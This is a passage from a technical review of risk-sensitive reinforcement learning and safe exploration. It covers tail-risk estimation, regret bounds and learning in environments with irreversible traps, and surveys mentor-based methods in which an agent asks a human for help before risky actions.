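| 0.001 | 1 in 1,700 | 5,100 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 29,000 | 88,000 |
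| 0.01 | 1 in 2.2 million | 6.6 million |
| 0.02 | 1 in 24 billion | 72 billion |

The evidence needed grows roughly as exp(θ × loss), so a strongly risk-averse agent can't establish from experience alone that pushing is acceptable. Showing with 95% confidence that the hazard is at most 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 pushes without an accident. If the hazard is exactly 1 in 10,000, the claim is true, but the agent has only a 5% chance of completing all those pushes safely. A single accident in n pushes raises the upper bound on the hazard from 3/n to 4.7/n.

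The bound assumes independent trials and a constant hazard, and it gives no information about the size of the loss. If the loss is terminal, the agent would also have to risk its own termination to collect the data.

### Averages that miss the catastrophe

An agent could estimate E[exp(−θR)] without first estimating the hazard, by averaging exp(−θR) over a sample of pushes. At θ = 0.01 the true certainty equivalent is −114, and accidents contribute about 69% of the expected value. A sample of 1,000 pushes usually contains no accident and gives an estimated certainty equivalent of 2. With one accident the estimate is about −312, so no sample of this size gives an estimate near −114. Reducing the standard error of the average to 10% of the expected value takes about 470,000 pushes.

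With the Pareto loss, the true value is minus infinity, but every finite sample gives a finite estimate, which does not converge as the sample grows. The largest loss in 1 million pushes is typically about 7,300, which gives an estimate of around −4,500 at θ = 0.005. With 100 million pushes, it is typically about 41,000, and the estimate falls to about −37,000.

Importance sampling reduces the noise if the agent has a simulator. The agent simulates a different model, in which accidents are common, and multiplies each result by its true probability divided by its simulated probability. If half the simulated pushes cause an accident, about 14 pushes achieve the 10% error that previously took 470,000. The best model is the exponentially tilted one from the variational formula, which here has a hazard of 69%. Every weighted result is then the same number, so one push would be enough, but constructing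 that model requires knowing the value being estimated.

Calculating the weights also requires knowing the true hazard of 1 in 10,000, so importance sampling saves computation but provides no evidence about the hazard. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) adds that one must know which way to shift the random inputs to produce bad outcomes. That direction may not be obvious for a large portfolio of complicated financial contracts.

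### Extrapolating from moderate losses

Extreme-value theory uses moderately bad outcomes to estimate worse ones. For a wide class of distributions, the excess Y of a loss over a high threshold u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If s is the probability of exceeding u divided by α, the average loss over the worst fraction α is about

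u + (σ/(1 − ξ)) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ].

Suppose an agent has records of 1,000 accidents with the Pareto loss and wants the average of the worst 0.1%. The sample average uses only one accident. With a threshold of 2,000, about 125 accidents contribute to the estimate. With the true parameters, ξ = 1/3 and σ = 1,333, the formula gives the exact answer, 28,000.

The result is sensitive to the estimated shape. With the same mean excess of 2,000, it is about 13,700 if ξ is 0 and 44,700 if ξ is 0.5. The sign of ξ matters even more to an agent with an exponential criterion, because a positive ξ makes the criterion infinitely bad at every θ. A negative ξ implies a maximum possible loss, which is extrapolated from the data.

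Davar and colleagues build this estimate into a policy-gradient method, which repeatedly adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that lowers the estimated CVaR. In each round, they simulate complete runs, choose a threshold automatically with goodness-of-fit tests and fit the tail. If no threshold fits, they use the sample average instead. They then change each parameter slightly to find that direction. They report that the method outperforms standard methods based on the sample distribution, and they apply it to hedging a financial option.

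Changing the parameters one by one is too slow for a neural network. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) computes all the slopes at once by differentiating the tail estimate with the threshold held fixed. In its hedging test, the resulting policies behaved in normal conditions much like policies trained on sample CVaR, but lost less in extreme scenarios. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) instead fits a separate tail, with its own ξ and σ, to the distribution of returns from each state and action.

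The fitting procedure can hide the heaviest tails. Pérez Mendoza and Godin estimate the shape as

ξ = ½ (1 − (mean excess)²/variance of the excesses),

which is below ½ whatever the data are. If the true ξ is 0.8, the estimate is still below 0.5. Davar and colleagues likewise keep estimates of ξ away from 1, to stop the CVaR estimate from exploding. Such limits stabilise training, but they rule out by assumption the tails that would do the most damage.

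### Learning from single transitions

A learning agent that sees one transition at a time must average the exponentials exp(−θR) before it takes the logarithm. For a single push, −(1/θ) ln exp(−θR) equals R, so an agent that averages the logarithms gets the ordinary mean of 1.9 at any θ and loses all its risk aversion.

Vivek Borkar's Q-learning algorithm of 2002 does this for the long-run rate. It keeps an estimate ψ(x, a) for each state and action. After a cost c and a move to state y, it moves the estimate a small step towards

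exp(θc) × [lowest ψ(y, b) over actions b]/ψ(x₀, a₀),

where x₀ and a₀ are a fixed reference state and action. This is relative value iteration with one observed next state in place of the expectation, and ψ(x₀, a₀) converges to e^(θλ), where λ is the optimal rate.

For total reward, Su and colleagues prove that the Q-learning method described earlier converges only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever. They tested the EVaR version on gambler's ruin and on a grid world where each move has a 9% chance of going astray, possibly taking the agent off a cliff. At α = 20%, the learned values matched the exact ones after about 20,000 samples. Slips are frequent in that world, but 20,000 pushes in the running example would include only two accidents on average.

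The grid-world policy reported as optimal for α = 60% can't be optimal at that level. In simulations, it had a mean return of −0.074, while the policy for α = 20% had a mean of 1.92 and only positive returns. EVaR never exceeds the mean, so the first policy's EVaR at α = 60% is negative, which is worse than the second policy's because EVaR is positive when all returns are positive.

### An actor-critic method

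Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, replace the table of values with two small neural networks. The critic estimates V(x), the expected value of exp(−θ × future return), and the actor chooses the actions. After a reward r and a move from x to y, both learn from the difference

exp(−θr) V(y)^β − V(x).

A positive difference means the outcome was worse than expected. The critic then raises V(x), and the actor should make the chosen action less likely. The published formula for the actor has the opposite sign for risk-averse agents, which is probably a misprint given the results. With discounting, the equation behind the method holds only approximately, and the approximation improves as β approaches 1.

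In their main experiment, Noorani and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a moving cart, then tested them with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. At the training length, the agents reached similar average performance, but the risk-neutral agent needed 5,000 training episodes and the risk-sensitive ones 2,000. When the length changed, risk-averse agents with θ between 0.001 and 0.01 had a much better average over their worst 10% of results. On a two-link pendulum, the advantage held only for small changes. In a simulated lunar landing, the agents trained for 1,750 episodes in wind of strength 5 and were tested in strengths of up to 15. The agent with θ = 0.01 learned to land nearly optimally, while the risk-neutral agent learned no useful policy.

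These results support the modest claim that slight risk aversion can make a learned controller less sensitive to errors in its model. Some of the benefit may not come from caution, because risk-seeking agents also outperformed the risk-neutral one in several tests. The tests also involve little aversion to large losses. In the cart task the discounted return is at most 100, so θ × return never exceeds 1 for these actor-critic agents, whereas the agent in the running example stops pushing only when θ × loss reaches 3.6. Noorani and colleagues advise keeping θ as close to zero as possible while it still has an effect, because larger values can exceed the machine's precision.

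### The price of caution in samples

Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that slow learning is unavoidable under the exponential criterion. They consider K episodes of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1. The agent's regret is the total shortfall, over all episodes, of its policies' certainty equivalents from the best achievable one. If K and H are large enough, there are problems in which the expected regret of any algorithm is at least a constant times

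((exp(θH/2) − 1)/θ) × √(T ln T), with T = KH.

At θ = 0.1, the first factor is about 1,500 for episodes of 100 steps and 220,000 for 200 steps, for a reason similar to the one behind the table of safe pushes. An event with a probability of about exp(−θH) can noticeably change the certainty equivalent if it removes a whole episode's reward, but the agent needs about exp(θH) episodes to see it once.

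Fei and colleagues also give two algorithms with regret proportional to √T, apart from logarithmic terms. They call the algorithms nearly optimal, but the regret bounds contain a factor of exp(3θH²), which is e³⁰⁰⁰ at θ = 0.1 and H = 100. Even an agent that learns nothing has a regret of at most KH, so the bounds are of little use unless θH² is small. Four of the authors published improved bounds in 2021.

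Nested measures can require just as much data. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) estimates the risk of each step from small batches of N transitions, and its regret bound contains a factor of N^(H−1), where H is the number of steps. With N = 2 and H = 20, this factor is about 500,000. Unlike the result of Fei and colleagues, this is only an upper bound, so a better method might avoid the factor. Work in this area also commonly assumes bounded rewards. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026), for example, defines the exponential criterion only for bounded variables, which excludes heavy tails.

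The algorithms of Fei and colleagues explore by optimism, adding a bonus proportional to (exp(θH) − 1)/θ to the estimated value of any action the agent has rarely tried. The bonus is larger for a more risk-averse agent because it needs more evidence to value unfamiliar actions correctly. The agent can risk trying these actions in their setting because every episode starts afresh, whatever happened in the last one.

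## Learning when some mistakes cannot be undone

An agent that faces a terminal catastrophe has only one episode, a case that most learning theory does not cover. In this theory, a learner's regret is how much less total reward it earns than the best policy would, and the usual standard is only that average regret per period tends to zero. A learner can meet this standard by trying every action many times, as long as it can recover from each mistake.

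*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two ways researchers set this problem aside. Some assume that the environment has no traps, which are states that make regret grow linearly with time once the agent enters them. Others divide time into episodes, and either reset the agent after each one or measure its regret in a way that ignores traps it entered in earlier episodes. According to Kosoy, algorithms designed to have low regret of this last kind across a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

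### Two untried actions

In Kosoy's example, an agent can take a left or a right action. One earns 1 in every period and the other takes the agent to a state in which it never earns anything again, but the agent does not know which is which. If it starts with the left action with probability q, it loses everything with probability q in the world where left is harmful and 1 − q in the world where right is. One of these probabilities is at least ½, so in at least one of the worlds the agent's expected loss is at least half of what an informed agent would earn, however long it lives.

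Risk aversion doesn't help choose between the two actions. If the two worlds are equally likely, both actions have the same distribution of returns, so the mean, the exponential criterion, CVaR and EVaR all rank them equally. A planner that guards against both worlds can do no better than pick each action with equal probability.

Having a known safe action doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the agent knows that holding is safe and earns 1 per period. Pushing earns 2 and is either always harmless or fatal the first time. If the agent holds for t of its T periods and then pushes, its regret in the fatal world is about T − t, because its income stops. In the harmless world its regret is t, because it could have earned 1 more in each period of holding. The two regrets add up to T whatever t is, even if the agent never pushes, so one of them is at least T/2. Holding gives no information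 about pushing, so waiting longer only reduces regret in the fatal world by increasing it in the harmless one.

### Agents that must try everything

Low regret may be too strict a standard. A weaker one is asymptotic optimality, which requires that in every environment a computer could simulate, the agent eventually does as well as possible from its current situation. An agent in a trap meets this standard because it has no better option left.

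Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this standard is dangerous. They assume that no course of action in the true environment brings almost maximal rewards forever. Under this assumption, with probability 1, every event either happens to an asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome "incapacitated" because a capable agent in the real world normally has many ways to destroy itself.

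The proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every sequence of actions in any situation that keeps recurring. If it stopped trying one, its experience would be equally consistent with a world in which one more attempt would bring maximal rewards forever, and in that world it would never become optimal. If every attempt at some sequence has at least a fixed positive probability of destroying the agent, the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually.

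A Bayesian agent that maximises expected return can avoid this result by giving up the guarantee. In an example from the same paper, one action earns ½ in every period. The other earns nothing until an unknown date and 1 in every period from then on, and the agent assigns probability ½ to that date never coming. With β = 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worthwhile, because it has a 25% chance of earning 1 immediately. If it fails in period 100, the probability that it will ever earn anything falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455 per period, less than the 0.5 from not trying, so the agent stops trying it. The agent may miss out on twice its income forever, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable.

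### Asking a mentor

An agent that can't learn safely by experiment needs another source of information. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor, such as a human doctor supervising an AI doctor. In each of T periods, the agent observes an input x, a list of m numbers describing its situation. It then either chooses an action or asks the mentor, in which case it sees and takes the mentor's action.

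The payoff μ(x, a) is 1 minus the hazard in that period, so the overall chance of survival is the product

μ(x₁, a₁) × μ(x₂, a₂) × … × μ(x_T, a_T).

The agent never observes these payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own on the same inputs.

The total regret, not just the average per period, must tend to zero as T grows. With an extra hazard of 1/√T per period, the average tends to zero, but over 10,000 periods the extra hazard is 1% in each, and the agent is almost certain not to survive. The share of periods in which the agent asks for help must also tend to zero, so that it becomes self-sufficient.

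The agent also needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that in situation x, the action the mentor would take in a similar situation x′ is almost as safe as the action the mentor would take in x. The two payoffs differ by at most K times the distance between x and x′, for some constant K.

### Why a few questions are not enough in general

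Even with local generalization, any agent that asks the mentor for help on a share of steps that tends to zero has a worst-case regret that tends to 1. Such an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some environment where the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other action's hazard rises from zero at the section's edges to a maximum in the middle, as steeply as local generalization allows. The safe action varies independently between sections, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking a question in one.

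For example, take a million periods, 1,000 questions, 10,000 sections and K = 1. A wrong choice has a hazard of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. At least 9,000 sections contain no question, so the agent has to guess in about 900,000 periods and is wrong in about half of them. Its chance of surviving 450,000 mistakes is about 1 in 77,000. The sections must outnumber the questions, but not by too much. With a million sections, the hazards would be so small that the agent would survive with a probability of about 88%.

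### When asking works

The agent can succeed if it knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. A common measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each input. The class of rules of the form "push below some water level and hold above it" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule has the agent hold at one level and push at a higher one. In the impossibility proof, the mentor's choices in different sections are independent, so the VC dimension grows with the number of sections.

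If the class has only a finite VC dimension, the inputs must also be spread out, so that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. If an adversary can pick each input exactly, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner. The Littlestone dimension of the water-level rules is infinite because the adversary can always pick a level the agent is still unsure about.

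The algorithm combines a standard learning method, Hedge, with a check for familiarity. Hedge gives a weight to every policy in the class, or in a finite approximation of it. At random times, the agent asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently. Otherwise, it picks a policy with probability proportional to its weight. The agent takes the action this policy proposes only if it finds a similar input on which the mentor took the same action. If it finds none, it asks for help.

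Suppose water levels range from 0 to 1 and the mentor pushes only below a certain level. Each 0.01 above that level adds 1 in 10,000 to the hazard of pushing. If the agent counts levels within 0.01 of each other as similar, it never pushes at a hazard above 1 in 10,000. Hedge limits the number of mistakes and the familiarity check limits the extra hazard from each, so together they limit the total.

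Over T periods, with each input described by m numbers, the regret is at most proportional to T^(−1/(2m+1)) and the number of questions to T^((4m+1)/(4m+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million periods, these powers correspond to a regret of 1% and questions in 10% of periods when m = 1, and to 52% and 72% when m = 10.

### Earning rewards in an irreversible world

The 2024 model compares the agent with the mentor on the same inputs and counts only survival. In an MDP, the agent must also earn rewards, and its actions determine which states it reaches. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to MDPs with infinitely many states, some of which may be impossible to leave. It measures regret by comparing the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned in a separate run from the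 same starting state. An agent that enters a trap the mentor would have avoided therefore keeps adding to its regret for as long as it runs.

The proof uses three reductions, each turning a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. It starts with a learner that sees the correct action after every period. If the learner instead sees the correct action in only k randomly chosen periods out of T, its regret grows by a factor of at most about T/k, so a learner that makes at most d mistakes with full information now makes at most about dT/k.

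The second reduction adds the familiarity check. If the agent requires a precedent within distance ε, each mistake adds at most Kε to the hazard. A smaller ε lowers this bound, but the agent must ask more questions because the number of regions to cover grows as 1/εᵐ.

The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. Since the agent never sees payoffs, the bound on its extra hazard holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving into particular groups of states. The bound then implies that the agent's distribution over states and its reward in each period stay close to the mentor's. Regret over all T periods is at most T + 1 times this bound.

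With the best choice of k and ε, the regret and the number of questions both grow at most as fast as T^((2m+1)/(2m+2)), again ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The table sets those factors to 1, so it shows only how the bounds scale.

| Numbers describing a state (m) | Regret and questions per period over a million periods | Periods needed to reduce both to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
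| 3 | 18% | 100 million |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

The agent uses the horizon T to decide how often to ask the mentor and how close a precedent must be. Plaut and colleagues note that the agent doesn't need to know T if it plans for successive blocks of time, each twice as long as the last. The bounds on extra hazard in these blocks eventually shrink almost geometrically, so their sum over all blocks is finite. If the mentor's own hazards also have a finite sum, the agent can have a positive chance of surviving forever.

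This extension needs a stronger form of local generalization. When the agent copies what the mentor would do in a similar state, the next-state probabilities must be almost the same as if the mentor had acted in the current state. The agent must also observe the state fully and measure distances between states exactly.

### Delegation to a sane mentor

Kosoy gave an earlier guarantee for a narrower class of problems. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes an MDP with finitely many states and the mentor's policy in it. The agent draws a hypothesis in proportion to its current probability, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. It deletes hypotheses that become too improbable. Before each action, it checks that the mentor has some chance of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it lets the mentor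 choose.

The mentor must be "ε-sane", meaning that it never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run average, and that in every state it has a probability above ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. With such a mentor, one question is enough to solve the problem of the two untried actions. But the condition is strict, because in the terminal version of the running example a sane mentor can never push, however small the hazard.

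Total regret is at most proportional to (1 − β)^(−3/4), and the number of delegated choices is at most proportional to (1 − β)^(−1/4). At β = 0.9999, these powers are 1,000 and 10, while the maximum discounted reward is 10,000. But the regret bound also includes the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. With that many hypotheses, even if every other constant were 1, the bound would be lower than the maximum reward only for 1 − β below one in a trillion.

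### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow environments that depend on the whole history and never repeat a state. Their agent has a countable list of models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. In each period, it collects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold κ, such as 95%, and then plans for the worst of them.

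The agent decides whether to ask the mentor by drawing one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculating how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking tends to zero.

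The agent can also improve on the mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns ½. For any κ, the agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run.

| | Requirement on the mentor | Environment | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Follows a policy from a known, learnable class | Infinitely many states, but similar states behave alike | Average shortfall from the mentor's own run tends to zero |
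| Kosoy | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | One of finitely many finite MDPs | Average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero as β approaches 1 |
| Cohen and Hutter | Follows a policy from a countable list | Any environment on a countable list | Eventually does at least as well as the mentor from the agent's current position |

The last guarantee is weak on its own, because an agent in a trap only has to do as well as the mentor would from inside it. Cohen and Hutter therefore rely on a separate safety theorem.

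### Can caution protect against unknown dangers?

Risk-sensitive and robust objectives change how an agent weighs the dangers it already considers possible. Cohen and colleagues include them in their list of safe-exploration methods, which covers exponential costs, limits on variance and planning for the worst model in a confidence region. In the example with a known safe action, such an objective can make the agent push later or never, but it provides no evidence about whether pushing is fatal.

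In *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, Shabadi and Alur (2025) apply these objectives when the dangers are observable. Their method chooses which trained agents to combine for a task, such as flying a drone through one of two rooms. It samples runs of each agent, records the worst loss in each run and picks the combination with the lowest value-at-risk. As with samples of pushes, the method can't account for a crash too rare to appear in the sampled runs.

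Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem is the strongest counterexample to the view that an objective can't protect against unknown dangers. It covers any event that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory, and the designer doesn't have to describe the event or even think of it. The probability that the agent itself ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − κ)/w,

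where w is the initial probability of a particular alternative model. This model agrees with the true one until the event happens, and then gives zero reward for ever.

Until the event happens, the alternative model predicts exactly as well as the true one, so the evidence can't count against it. If κ is close enough to 1, the alternative model probably always stays among those the agent plans for. Under that model, any action that causes the event has zero value, so the agent either chooses another action or asks the mentor.

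The theorem shows that a robust objective can protect an agent from dangers that nobody has identified, if the set of models is rich enough. The agent avoids all new actions rather than learning which ones are dangerous. If the mentor would never push, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never push either, even if pushing is harmless. But if the mentor has pushed even once, pushing has a precedent and the theorem no longer rules it out, so the theorem gives no protection against an accident that follows 1 in 10,000 pushes.

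The required pessimism can also be extreme. If w is one in a million, keeping the probability of a first occurrence below 1% requires a κ of at least 0.99999999. The designer doesn't know w, and the calculations are intractable for any large class of models.

With κ this high, the agent may plan for a model in which every action leads to zero reward. It then asks the mentor, which provably happens only finitely often. Without a mentor, the agent would have no basis for choosing an action. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which Gaskett found that planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good. Less extreme pessimism can also stop learning, as in the earlier robust example, where the agent always holds and so never discovers that the hazard is low.

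A pessimistic objective can help an agent learn about danger if the agent has someone to ask. In Cohen and Hutter's design, a lower worst-case value makes the agent ask more often, and it learns about the danger from the answers, not from the objective itself.

### Experiments

In most experiments, the learning agent can fail as often as it needs to. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a recent example. Its agent controls the acceleration of a simulated point mass that has to cross a slippery lake of 36 by 36 cells, a third of which are holes. Some of the holes form rows with alternating gaps, so the route winds back and forth. With probability 0.3, the ice turns the commanded direction by 90 degrees. The agent receives a reward only at the goal, and falling into a hole ends the episode.

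The agent has an expert to guide it, but the expert plans the shortest route and ignores the slipping, so it passes too close to the holes and never reaches the goal. A standard learning method without the expert never leaves the start.

| Method | Episodes that reach the goal |
|---|---|
| Expert alone | 0% |
| Copying the expert, then learning by trial and error | 0% |
| Kickstarting, which partly trains the agent to imitate the expert | 4% |
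| Jump-start learning, in which the expert begins each episode | 28% |
| Adaptive guidance | 98.5% |

The successful agent kept the expert's general route but learned to avoid the holes. This shows that even an expert that always fails can be useful if the learner is free to depart from its advice. But the learner could fall into holes during training and start again, like the lunar-landing agents of Noorani and colleagues. If the 1.5% of crossings that still failed all ended in falls, and a fall were final, the trained agent would have only about an even chance of surviving 46 crossings.

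Cohen and colleagues tested an agent called Mentee in a simple environment where some mistakes were irreversible. Mentee explores only by letting a mentor act, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They report that it outperformed both its weak mentor and several asymptotically optimal agents. The result supports leaving exploration to a mentor, but a test in a simple environment gives little evidence of how many times such an agent would need its mentor to act in a complex one.

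### Fallible mentors

Mentors make mistakes, and this affects the guarantees differently. Kosoy's proof no longer applies if the mentor may enter a trap. The results of Plaut and colleagues still hold, but they guarantee only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each period has less than a 0.005% chance of avoiding one for 100,000 periods, so even an agent that is certain to cause a catastrophe has a regret of at most 0.005%. Plaut and colleagues (2024) argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

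However, a mentor can protect an agent from dangers the mentor doesn't recognise. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may avoid a complicated and harmful sequence of actions because it would never occur to them. An agent that does only what its mentor does would then avoid it too, whereas a supervisor who watches the agent and intervenes might not notice the danger in time.

### Measuring familiarity

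Plaut and colleagues' agent is safe only if it can tell when a situation is new. They acknowledge that their assumption amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. However, the agent needs to know only how far a situation is from the nearest precedent, though this requires a suitable way of describing situations. For example, if cancer risk rises abruptly for X-ray spots larger than 3 mm, a good description would place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart.

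This reply shows what the detector has to do, but it doesn't make the detector easier to build. If a dam with a hidden crack looks exactly like a sound one, the agent will find a precedent and won't ask. The Bayesian agents need a list of models that contains the true one and a practical way to update the models' probabilities, rather than a measure of distance. Either way, the designer has to supply knowledge that the agent can't safely acquire by experiment.

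### The cost of asking

Questions take up the mentor's time, and someone has to be available in every period in case the agent asks. The rates above imply that an agent in a complicated environment would ask about a large share of its decisions for a very long time. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting the agent with a record of the mentor's past decisions, so that it doesn't have to ask about every kind of situation.

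They would also like agents to learn caution without a mentor, from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. A person who has had food poisoning, for example, may become more careful with food. Their model doesn't include this kind of learning, which works only if dangerous actions give some warning. In the terminal version of the running example there is no warning, because every push before the fatal one looks safe.
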